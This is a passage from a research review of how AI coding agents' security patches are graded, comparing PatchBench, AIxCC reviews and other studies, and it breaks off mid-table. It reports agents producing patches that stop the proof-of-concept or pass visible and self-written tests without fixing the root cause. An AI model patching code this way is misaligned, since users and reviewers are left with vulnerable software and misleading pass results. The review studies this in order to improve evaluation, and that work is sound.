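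The task came from SEC-bench, which grades patches by the PoC alone. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in a 300-task version of the benchmark. The developers had fixed 92 of the vulnerabilities by changing code outside the functions named in the crash report. For 64% of those 92, the agent passed with a patch that changed a function named in the report. Such a patch may be correct, but rerunning the PoC can't determine whether it is.

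### How Shen and colleagues built the tasks

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The vulnerabilities come from ARVO, a collection of historical bugs that researchers can still reproduce. Shen and colleagues turned them into tasks as follows:

1. **Find where the fix belongs.** They listed the functions that the developers' fix changed, or that used a definition it changed.
2. **Keep the bugs that crash elsewhere.** They recorded the *call trace*, the chain of functions that have called one another, at two moments: when the program first reached a function that needed fixing, and when it crashed. They kept a bug only if the functions to fix were absent from the crash trace and the two traces had little in common.
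3. **Move the bug to newer code.** Reversing the developers' fix gives a change that puts the bug back. They searched the project's history for the newest version where this change still fitted, the PoC caused the same error and the developers' fix removed it.
4. **Rewrite the code around the bug.** They renamed variables, reordered blocks and restructured conditions without changing what the code did. The old fix no longer fitted, so an agent couldn't pass by reproducing it from memory.
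5. **Check the reference patch by hand.** They removed unrelated changes and discarded any task whose official fix missed the root cause. For Skia, a graphics library, ARVO listed a "fix" that only changed how the fuzzing entry program read its input, so the old PoC no longer triggered the bug.
6. **Confirm that grading is possible.** They kept tasks where a fuzzer worked and where the project's tests compiled and at least one passed with the reference patch.

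The measure of similarity in step 2 is

overlap = functions in both traces ÷ functions in either trace

and it had to be at most one half. Suppose the path to the faulty compiler code in mruby is `main`, `load`, `compile`, `assign`, and the path to the crash is `main`, `load`, `run`, `set_string`, `get_args`. (These names are simplified.) The traces share two of seven functions, so the overlap is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the bug qualifies.

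### Fuzzing around the attack and sorting the inputs

For each task, Shen and colleagues fuzzed the vulnerable program in two ways, for ten minutes each.

*Directed* fuzzing changes the PoC input so that the program follows the same path up to some decision point, then takes a different branch. Many of the resulting inputs reach the code that a patch is likely to change. *Undirected* fuzzing tries to reach as much of the program as possible, wherever the bug is. Directed fuzzing produced a median of 33 new attacks per vulnerability, compared with 4 from undirected fuzzing. AutoPatchBench uses undirected fuzzing for ten minutes, so it may try few new attacks on the bug it is supposed to test.

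The researchers then ran every input on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the reference patch:

| Vulnerable program | Program with the reference patch | Input goes into |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the target error | No error | The crashing set |
| No error | No error | The benign set |

An input that crashes both programs belongs to neither set. This keeps unrelated bugs out of the grade, but a flawed reference patch would also exclude the attacks it fails to stop, which is why the manual check in step 5 matters.

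An agent's patch has to meet two conditions. The **security condition** is that no input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error. The patched program may reject the input or process it properly. The **semantic condition** is that the program behaves as it does with the reference patch, and it involves three checks:

- No benign input causes a sanitizer error.
- Every benign input gives the same final output as the reference version. To compare outputs, the researchers changed the fuzzing entry programs to record results such as decoded values and generated files. They ran the reference version three times and discarded inputs whose results varied.
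- The project's tests still pass, apart from any that fail with the reference patch too.

Random inputs are often so malformed that a program rejects them all, which leaves no output to compare. For such tasks, the researchers wrapped each input in the smallest valid file the program would accept.

The mruby patch could fail either condition. An assignment to part of an array could trigger the remaining bad read, and an assignment whose first argument is an actual array would give the wrong output without crashing.

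### Results for 11 agents

Shen and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. They ran all six in OpenHands, an open-source agent, and two of them also in their makers' own agents, Codex and Claude Code. They also tested the top three systems from AIxCC, which were Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck. All the agents received the PoC and could rerun it as they worked.

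In this table, a task counts as solved if the patch met both conditions. The last column shows the PoC check's false discovery rate, calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Stopped the PoC | Stopped the whole crashing set | Solved | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 41% |
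| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 47% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 48% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 43% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 41% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% | 46% |
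| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 36% |

The PoC check alone inflates the average score by a factor of 1.83. Adding new attacks lowers the average from 83.1% to 65.9%, a little under half of the total drop, and adding the semantic condition lowers it to 45.3%.

The ranking changes too. GPT-5 in OpenHands ranks fourth by the PoC but eighth by tasks solved. It stopped the PoC on 205 tasks and solved 90, while Buttercup stopped it on only 154 and solved 91. RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks but had the lowest false discovery rate. Its software lets the model give up when it isn't confident, which may be why a smaller share of its passing patches were wrong.

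A higher spending limit didn't help much. In the main results, agents could spend up to $5 per task, except for Atlantis, which had $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once. Raising Codex's limit to $25 increased its score from 59.2% to 61.5%, and the score had stopped rising by $15. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

These scores are probably lower than the same agents would get on a more typical mix of vulnerabilities, because PatchBench leaves out the bugs that are easiest to locate. *Prism* (2026) describes another repair system, which fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from AIxCC. It fixed 90% of those whose fix location appeared in the crash trace, but only 62% (13 of 21) of those whose fix location did not.

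### Scores for newer models

Newer models have done well on other security benchmarks in which a patch must also preserve behaviour. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reported results in November for 250 tasks in eight languages. The agent receives a repository and a description of what attackers might try, but must find the vulnerabilities itself. Its patch must then block the researchers' exploits and pass tests of the original features. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of its attempts, Gemini 4 Argon on 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 64.2%.

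Vals AI's *CyberBench*, updated the same month, grades patches more like PatchBench. It reruns the PoC and compares the patched program with the maintainers' version on hidden inputs. However, its headline score also includes separate tasks in which the model must find a crashing input. On this combined score, GPT-6 Sol has 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 77.9%. GPT-6 Astra has 41.1%, but Vals AI counts refusing a security task as a failure, so refusals may explain part of its low score.

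The tasks are too different to compare these scores with PatchBench's 59.2%. The scores also don't show how many more patches would have passed if tested only on the PoC or exploit, so they aren't enough to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

### How the rejected patches went wrong

Shen and colleagues read patches that had stopped the PoC but failed their validation, and found four patterns.

The most common reason for rejection was an incomplete check near the crash. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 rejected patches, 47 of Claude Code's 87 and 39 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 72. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex's patch enlarged one list just before the point where the program had been writing past its end. Other inputs put the same bad values into different lists, which still overflowed.

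A patch can stop every attack and still fail because it changes the code in the wrong place and leaves or creates wrong output. Assimp, a library for 3D models, had a loop that skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces in the finished model.

Deleting the code that crashes is sometimes correct, such as when a program releases the same memory twice and one of the releases must be removed. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

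A check that is too broad rejects valid inputs along with the attack. Shen and colleagues found that agents write such checks less often than ones that are too narrow.

They give a full count only for the incomplete checks, and not all of those patches let attacks through. Codex had 41 incomplete checks, but only 33 of its 81 rejected patches failed on the crashing set, so at least eight of the 41 must have been rejected for their effect on normal behaviour.

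Manual reviews of the AIxCC tasks, where patches already had to pass the project's tests, found a different mix. Zhang and colleagues judged 38% of the passing patches from Claude Code to be wrong, and 46% of those from MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent that is part of Atlantis. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and ten combinations of model and agent. Between 20% and 40% of the passing patches were wrong, depending on the combination. The reviewers sorted 145 wrong patches by type, allowing more than one type per patch:

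| Fault | Times found |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom instead of the root cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

The biggest problem here was changed behaviour, whereas in PatchBench it was an incomplete check. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the AIxCC bugs were basic, with a cause visible in the sanitizer's report, so an agent would more often have started in the right part of the code.

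### Does comparing programs reject good patches?

*Differential testing* means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing what they do. AutoPatchBench and PatchBench both use it, but they compare different things.

Meta published AutoPatchBench's first results in April 2025. Its test system, much simpler than today's agents, showed a model the functions in the crash trace and had it rewrite one of them. On 113 of the easier tasks, each model produced a patch that compiled and stopped the PoC for about 60% of the tasks. After fuzzing and differential testing, only 5% to 11% of the tasks still had a passing patch. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

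Those models are long out of date, but Meta also used one of them to find out how accurate the comparison was. Llama 4 Maverick had produced 73 patches that stopped the PoC. Security experts reviewed 44 that had also survived fuzzing:

| | Comparison accepted | Comparison rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judged correct | 5 | 0 |
| Experts judged wrong | 7 | 32 |

The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches and rejected none of the correct ones. Even so, seven of the 12 patches that passed every automated check were wrong, a false discovery rate of 58%.

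Shen and colleagues object that AutoPatchBench's comparison of internal values can reject good patches, because two programs can reach the same result through different internal values. Suppose the developers of the image viewer from earlier cut the stored number of colours from 300 to 256, while an agent leaves the number at 300 but copies only the first 256 colours. If nothing else uses the number, both versions display the same picture, but the comparison can still reject the agent's patch because the stored numbers differ.

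Meta's experiment can't rule this out, since it included only five correct patches. The method rejected none of them, but by the formula for a run of tests without a failure, that result is compatible with a true rejection rate as high as 45%. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberGym-E2E* that the method can also accept a bad patch, because a patch that introduces a related vulnerability may still produce matching values.

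PatchBench avoids part of the problem by comparing only the final output. When Shen and colleagues removed only this check, the agents' scores rose by 8.1 percentage points on average, and by as much as 11.3 points for GPT-5 in OpenHands. For Codex, removing the check let through 18 more patches. The researchers read all 18 and found that every one was wrong. Fifteen had made their change in the wrong place, and three rejected valid inputs. This is good evidence that the output check catches wrong patches that the other checks miss, though it covers only one agent, and the researchers didn't review every patch that failed for other reasons.

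### What the extra inputs missed

Some wrong patches passed all the checks. Shen and colleagues reviewed the accepted patches from two agents and found that 7.1% of Codex's (about nine of 126) and 6.8% of Atlantis's (about seven of 103) left the root cause partly unfixed. If Codex's nine were rejected, its score would fall from 59.2% to about 55%. Shen and colleagues say these patches passed because they altered the surrounding program state in ways that none of the inputs exercised.

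Results from the AIxCC final also suggest that more inputs reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues report that the more accurate systems ran several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model review the patch. Two of these systems still had 16% and 21% of their patches judged wrong. A third, which fuzzed each patch for five minutes, had none, but the reviewers suspect this was partly because it submitted only patches that passed strict filters. The systems were few and differed in several ways, so it is hard to say how much the fuzzing contributed.

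### Comparing a patch with the vulnerable program

A team fixing a new vulnerability has no reference patch, so *DeepDiff* uses the vulnerable program as the reference instead. On inputs that don't crash the vulnerable program, a good patch should usually leave the program's behavior unchanged.

One of its examples comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. OpenSC turned a name into a number and used it as a position in a list without checking that the list was long enough. One patch got a condition backwards, so it rejected every name that OpenSC could read, valid or not. The patch stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests. Any valid name exposes the mistake, because the vulnerable program creates a file for it and the patched one refuses.

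The researchers tried the method on 251 wrong patches, made by slightly altering developers' fixes, and on 134 correct ones. A language model read each patch and suggested inputs that might reveal a difference. Running the patched program on those inputs and looking only for new crashes or build failures caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the patched program's behaviour with the vulnerable program's on the same inputs caught 64%. Most of the gain came from the comparison, but the inputs mattered too, since the comparison caught only 10% when the inputs were simple mutations of the PoC.

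*DeepDiff* also raised false alarms on 18% of the correct patches. The tool's limitations caused 29% of these false alarms. Developers sometimes deliberately change behaviour on harmless inputs. One OpenSC fix, for example, made a function report errors it had previously ignored. *DeepDiff* therefore treats a difference in behaviour as a reason for a developer to look at the patch, and supplies the input that reveals it. Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, uses tools including differential testing and fuzzing to check changes before a person reviews them (Google DeepMind, 2025).

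For the mruby bug, comparing patches with the vulnerable program could favour the wrong one. When the first argument is a genuine array, the vulnerable program uses the wrong arguments without crashing. The agent's patch preserves that behaviour, so it would pass, while the developers' fix would be flagged because it corrects the behaviour.

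## Which security faults stay hidden behind a pass, and who finds them?

A patch can pass its tests and still leave the program open to attack. Some flaws remain because the repair was incomplete, the patch introduces others, and some had been in the code for years before the repair. Experts who read the patches find many of these faults, while static analysers and language models miss a good share of them.

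### Four kinds of hidden fault

The systemd flaw that crashed only on the second run of its PoC involved a *dangling pointer*, the address of memory that the program has already freed. In their review of AIxCC, Zhang and colleagues found patches that fixed the problem in one piece of code that called the faulty memory function but left the function itself unchanged. Other code that calls the function can still trigger the original flaw by using the old address.

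The competition's version of shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, had five buffer overflows in one long function that reads JSON, a common data format. All five repeated the same mistake on different lines, so a patch that corrects one stops its PoC but leaves the other four. Three of the competing systems fixed overflows they had no PoC for, in some cases because they recognised the pattern.

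A patch can introduce a new flaw. Another patch for the systemd flaw removed a call that freed memory, so the program leaked memory instead. An attacker who can trigger a leak often enough may be able to exhaust the machine's memory. Someone who can influence what an agent reads might also introduce a flaw deliberately, by steering the agent towards a patch that works correctly but is vulnerable.

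**An older, unrelated flaw.** *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing proofs of concept (PoCs) for 1,507 known vulnerabilities. In the process, the agents happened to find nine unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

A repair score should count the original flaw against a patch if any route still triggers it, because the task was to remove that flaw. It should also count any new flaws that the patch introduces. Counting an older, unrelated flaw would be unfair, because the agent had no reason to look for it and a perfect fix of the reported bug would leave it in place.

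Copies of the same flaw are harder to judge. An agent that fixes an overflow on one line has done what was required if the task describes only that overflow. But a published patch shows attackers what to look for elsewhere in the code, so a careful developer would search for copies. AIxCC listed the five shadowsocks overflows as separate vulnerabilities, so each fix earned credit. A benchmark could fairly mark an agent down for missing copies if its instructions included looking for them.

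When a grader finds an input that crashes the patched program, running the same input on two other versions helps to identify the fault:

| Fault | Vulnerable program | With the agent's patch | With the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flaw by another route | Crash | Crash | No crash |
| Same flaw elsewhere | Crash | Crash | Crash, unless the developers fixed the copies too |
| New flaw | No crash | Crash | No crash |
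| Older, unrelated flaw | Crash | Crash | Crash |

If the developers fixed only the reported line, a copy of the flaw gives the same results as an unrelated flaw, and someone has to read the code to tell them apart. The table relies on a complete reference patch, as does PatchBench's sorting of inputs.

### Scanning code that passed its functional checks

Many security flaws don't cause a crash. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in Python code from seven agent frameworks. A framework connects a model to its tools, and four of the seven also divide the work among several model roles, such as planner, engineer and reviewer. All seven used GPT-4o-mini.

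The researchers chose 150 tasks. In 65 of them, the agent had to repair a real vulnerability in a single file. The other 85 gave it a piece of insecure code and required a secure version. The seven frameworks produced 1,030 usable results, which the researchers screened as follows:

1. They kept code that was valid Python and passed the available functional checks.
2. They ran Bandit, a static analyser for Python, and flagged any result with a severe warning.
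3. They searched the code for risky patterns and gave it a score. The score rose if the code both took input from a user and did something dangerous, such as running a shell command. They flagged high scores too.
4. One researcher read all 252 flagged results and dismissed 82 as false alarms.

That left 170 confirmed "silent failures":

| What went wrong | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
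| The agent left out a needed control | 82 | 48.2% | It limits the length of a user's text but still passes the text to the shell |
| The agent added a weakness | 52 | 30.6% | It writes a password or signing key into the source code |
| The agent added an inadequate defence | 36 | 21.2% | It checks a file path as if it were ordinary text |

A file path check is easy to get wrong. Suppose users may read only the folder `/srv/files`, and the program checks that each path starts with those characters. The path `/srv/files-private/payroll` starts with them too, so the check lets it through.

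In the shell example, the original attack still worked after the patch, which passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs. Rerunning an exploit would presumably have exposed many of the 82 patches that left out a control. These cases are therefore better evidence against grading security work with functional tests alone than against grading it with a PoC.

The 170 failures are 16.5% of 1,030, but that percentage isn't an estimate of how often agents leave hidden flaws. After the first 50 tasks, the researchers deliberately chose tasks that might show more of the patterns they were studying. More than half of the tasks weren't repairs of real programs. The failures also overlap, since 107 of the 170 came from 26 tasks where at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness.

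The study also missed any flaw that neither Bandit nor the pattern search could recognise, because nobody read code that both had passed. A missing permission check is harder to spot by pattern than a call to the shell, so the three shares may reflect the scanners' limits as much as the agents' mistakes. Classifying the flagged results also took judgement. A second researcher re-examined 35 cases and agreed with the first on 28 about whether the flaw was clear, partial or a false alarm.

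GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. Current models probably leave fewer obvious weaknesses, and the mix may differ, so the 48%, 31% and 21% shares don't necessarily apply to today's agents.

Bai and colleagues also found that the frameworks' own reviewers had rarely noticed the problems. In one task, the planner did not restrict file access to a safe folder, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the program after checking that it worked. But the study collected only flaws that were still there at the end, which excluded any that a reviewer had caught and the engineer had fixed. It therefore shows that AI reviewers miss some flaws, but it can't be used to estimate how many they catch.

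The frameworks with several roles added more new weaknesses, which made up 36% of their failures, compared with 20% for the single-agent frameworks. Some of the multi-role frameworks also produced configuration files and build scripts that the task hadn't required. A test of the repaired function wouldn't normally check those files, and neither would a reviewer who looked only at the code named in the task.

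### Experts who read patches that had passed

Shen and colleagues cite the AIxCC review as finding that 16% to 38% of patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The 16% is for Atlantis in the competition itself, while the 38% is for Claude Code in later runs by Zhang and colleagues. The range leaves out two competitors that had only 32% and 23% of their patches judged right, largely because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two tasks.

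In the later runs, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Each agent received the PoC, the sanitizer's report and the chain of function calls that led to the crash, and could write up to nine patches per vulnerability. Two experts then checked the patches that passed the automatic tests. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and the checking took about a week of one person's work.

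The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passes, or 38%. These seem to be counts of vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, because the remaining 33 match the number of vulnerabilities Claude Code fixed according to the review. If so, Claude Code never produced a correct patch for 38% of the vulnerabilities where it had a passing one. The share of individual patches that were wrong could well be higher.

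Some of the mistakes would be hard to notice without knowing the project or the type of attack. In one task, malicious XML could make PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, fetch outside data. Agents tightened the XML parser's settings but omitted a critical one. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, patches relied on the length written inside a packet, which an attacker can choose, instead of the length the program had already verified.

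In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 88 patches that their own agent, CodeRover-S, had written with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 88 had compiled and stopped the PoC, but the team judged only 40 correct. That gives a false discovery rate of 55%, higher than in the AIxCC review. One likely reason is that no functional tests had filtered out patches that broke the program.

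They then tried the agent on 45 unfixed vulnerabilities reported by Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz. It stopped the PoC in 33 cases, but the researchers considered only 12 of those patches correct. Developers had meanwhile fixed three of the 12 bugs, so the researchers sent the other nine patches to the projects and said that an AI agent had written them. Maintainers merged five, chose human-written fixes over two, and didn't reply about the other two. They rejected none as wrong, which suggests that the researchers' standard for "correct" was reasonable.

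The same 33 patches provided a small test of language models as reviewers. Each model received the sanitizer's report, the patch and the surrounding code, and had to decide whether the patch was correct:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches caught, of 21 | Correct patches accepted, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 13 | 8 |

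A team that merged every patch Claude Sonnet 4 approved would have merged 21 of the 33, including nine that were wrong. That is better than merging all of them, but the model is far from a substitute for an expert. The researchers used a simple prompt, and the models could read the code but not run it. Newer models that can write and run their own attacks may do much better.

### Testing more routes before anyone reads the patch

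*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on 353 small programs that language models built, each with several planted vulnerabilities. The median program has about 1,000 lines of code and six distinct ways to attack it. The agent gets a description of the program but isn't told where the flaws are. To pass, it has to find and fix all of them, and its version must survive every attack and still work.

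The best of 18 combinations of model and harness, which used the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3, passed 28.3% of the tasks. One using GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 26.1%. Scores were low partly because the agents had to search for the vulnerabilities, whereas most repair benchmarks describe them.

The researchers sorted 253 failed attempts by their main cause:

| Main cause | Attempts | Share |
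|---|---|---|
| Fixed some of the affected functions or routes and left others open | 96 | 37.9% |
| Misidentified the flaw or its location | 58 | 22.9% |
| Missed a rule of the application, such as who may do what | 52 | 20.6% |
| Broke required behaviour | 24 | 9.5% |
| Other or unclear | 23 | 9.1% |

The 96 incomplete repairs resemble the partial checks that PatchBench exposed with extra inputs. The tests here caught all 96 by attacking the routes that the repairs left open. A harness with only one attack per program would probably have passed some of them.

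An agent's own tests can also mislead it. Suppose an agent tries to repair a permission check and then confirms that the program refuses a forbidden request. A different check may have caused the refusal, so the repair could still be faulty and an attacker could get past it with a slightly different request. Luo and colleagues found that agents overlooked some gaps for this reason.

Some incomplete repairs passed even these tests. Two separate calls to a language model rated one patch for each task from 0 to 100, with the reference patch for comparison. A security expert decided the 41 cases in which the two ratings differed by more than 20 points. The expert judged that eight of the 100 patches that had passed every test were incomplete.

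That 8% is much lower than the shares of wrong passes in the AIxCC review and the CodeRover-S study, plausibly because the attacks were more thorough. But it looks like a minimum. If the expert read only the 41 disputed patches, as the procedure suggests, then no human read most of the 100 passing patches, and any flaw that both model calls missed would have gone undetected. The programs were also unusually easy to test thoroughly because the same system planted the flaws and wrote the attacks, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a real project.

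### 1Password's test of two frontier models

In August 2026, the security company 1Password published a large study of patches for recent vulnerabilities. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, define success as closing every known route for an exploit without wrongly changing how the application behaves. (The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".)

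They chose six serious vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each official fix changed several files, functions or routes through the code. All six vulnerabilities became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

The models were Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, both with access intended for security work. For each vulnerability, the researchers used nine prompts and three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a checker, and free exploration. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, as a real bug report might. Twenty attempts in each condition produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official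 fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and preserved behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the information was carefully checked and correct, and fell to 15% when it was wrong. The rates also varied a lot between the six vulnerabilities.

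More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability did so in a fragile way. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters before the text reached that component. This may stop the known attack, but an attacker might find another way to write the same command. A sturdier fix replaces the component with a restricted one that can't run dangerous code.

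The study graded every patch, including ones that would have failed a simple rerun of the exploit, so the 53.9% doesn't show what share of passing patches were wrong. It also doesn't describe ordinary repair work, because the researchers chose complicated vulnerabilities and put false leads in some of the prompts.

The grading is a bigger concern. Both the model that wrote a patch, in a fresh session, and the other model graded it, and the published rates average the two grades. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed, but a mistake that both models tend to make can pass both graders, so this check is weaker than the expert review of the AIxCC patches.

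*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, is openly hostile to the company but points to relevant passages in the paper. According to the post, the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The post also says that the Linux kernel's maintainers had published a fix for the Copy Fail vulnerability with an *off-by-one error*, a limit that is wrong by one, and corrected it in the next commit. The graders used the faulty version as their answer key. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in only 24. The researchers found all 248 by comparing the code with the corrected fix.

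Errors of this sort suggest that the true share of clean fixes was below 26%, at least for some of the vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin also quotes a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, while 1Password's summary gives 31%. The two figures presumably cover different runs or count different outcomes, so the benefit of correct guidance is uncertain. In both accounts, the fix rate with wrong guidance is about 15%.

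1Password has a commercial interest in the study. It sells password managers and tools that control access to company systems, and the study was the first project of its new research unit. A surprising result brings attention to the unit. The unit's web page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, presents the results next to product demonstrations, with the headline that AI-written patches still need expert review. But the company also released all 6,480 patches and the grading software, so critics can check its figures. It issued an updated version of the paper in October.

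According to 1Password, Anthropic responded that checking should rely on running the patched program rather than reading the code, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now. The Copy Fail result supports the first point, because a test at the exact limit could have exposed the off-by-one error without anyone having to notice it in the code.

### People leave fixes incomplete too

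CyberGym mainly tests whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities, but it also offers some evidence about human developers' fixes. An agent's proof of concept (PoC) succeeds if it crashes the unpatched program but not the version with the developers' fix. The agents produced 759 PoCs that crashed the fixed version. These counted as failures because they hadn't isolated the intended bug.

The researchers compared the crash reports from those PoCs with the reports for the original vulnerabilities and inspected the closest matches by hand. In 18 cases, across 15 projects, the developers had only partly fixed the original flaw. One of these flaws still affected the latest version of its project. The researchers then changed the benchmark to use the first complete fix in each case.

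The 18 are 1.2% of the 1,507 vulnerabilities, which is a poor estimate of how often developers leave fixes incomplete. The agents weren't trying to break the fixes, and the best of them reproduced only about a fifth of the original vulnerabilities. A deliberate search would presumably find more incomplete fixes.

Attackers search for such faults deliberately. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, tracks flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. By mid-June 2022 it had counted 18 that year, at least nine of which were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. The count includes only flaws that attackers chose to exploit, so it doesn't measure what share of all fixes are incomplete. But it does show that incomplete fixes can lead to real attacks, and that an old patch can help attackers find the next flaw.

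Benchmarks rarely show how people would have scored. Most treat the developers' fix as correct by definition, so the developers would score 100%. An agent that made the same mistake as the developers could also get full credit, as happened with Copy Fail. PatchBench avoids some of this by discarding official fixes that miss the root cause, but the remaining human patches are no longer a fair sample of human work.

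At least two studies have judged human and AI patches in the same way. METR's maintainers reviewed both without knowing which was which, but those patches were for ordinary bugs. Bai and colleagues cite a study that tried to bypass security patches of both kinds. The AI patches tended to add a minimal input check that simple attacks could still get past, while the human patches more often corrected the structure of the code.

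Comparing human and agent patches can be unfair even when both face the same attacks, because people have usually had the chance to revise their patches and the agents haven't, as in METR's study. The 1Password study has no human baseline. flyingpenguin points to two human fixes in the paper that were defective, one for Copy Fail and one for the web server freenginx, whose maintainers introduced a crash that any client could trigger. Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a reason not to assume that humans would score 100% when judging the models' 26%.

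## What changes when the agent can see the test, or is trained on it?

An agent passes a test more often when it has more information about the test, but many of the extra passing patches are not better fixes. Developers also train models on passing patches, and in an audit of three public training sets, 2% to 7% of the patches checked were judged wrong.

How a test can affect a patch depends on who sees it and when:

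| Type of test | How it can shape the patch |
|---|---|
| Hidden grading test | The agent can only guess what it checks, mostly from the issue |
| Visible test | The agent can rerun it after every edit and keep adjusting the patch until it passes |
| Test the agent writes | The same misunderstanding of the bug can end up in both the patch and the test |
| Test used as a training reward | It changes the model itself, and so its later patches for other bugs |

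A visible test puts an agent in roughly the position of GenProg, the older tool that searched until a patch passed.

### Build instructions and a readable attack

To see how much the information given to the model matters, Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the same bugs with different prompts. In one experiment they added the scripts for building and testing each project, and in another they added both those scripts and the PoC.

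| Bugs | Information added | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C/C++ | Build and test scripts | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| 62 in Go | Build and test scripts | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| 25 in Rust | Build and test scripts | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| 62 in Go | PoC as source code | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| 25 in C/C++ | PoC as a data file | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

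The build scripts made a large difference only in C and C++, where every project has its own way of compiling. Go and Rust have standard commands that an agent can guess. The 20-point gain amounts to only five bugs in a single run, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, a benchmark that supplies the scripts may report a much higher score for the same model, even though they contain nothing about the vulnerability.

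In Go, the PoC is a short program that calls the vulnerable library, so it shows the agent which function fails and how to trigger the failure. When given the PoC, the agent stopped the attack on 16 more bugs but passed the developers' tests on only four more. Among patches that stopped the attack, the share that failed the developers' tests rose from 40% to about 49%.

The C and C++ PoCs were mostly malformed data files, and showing them to the agent changed neither score. Le and colleagues point out that the agent can learn little from such a file, especially when the bug description already includes the sanitizer's report. Even without the file, the agent stopped 92% of the attacks, so the PoC score had little room to rise.

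### How much of an agent's own testing concerns the bug?

Agents that can't see the grading tests usually run their own checks. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how many of those checks could have detected the reported bug. In their example, an agent edits a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional settings, then writes a test that checks whether the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

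Xu and Wu ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks and recorded each check that the agent ran after its first edit. They then repeated the check on the original code, on the agent's version at that moment and on the developers' fixed version. For 2,548 checks that passed on the agent's version, they could compare all three:

| Original code | Developers' fix | What the agent's pass shows | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
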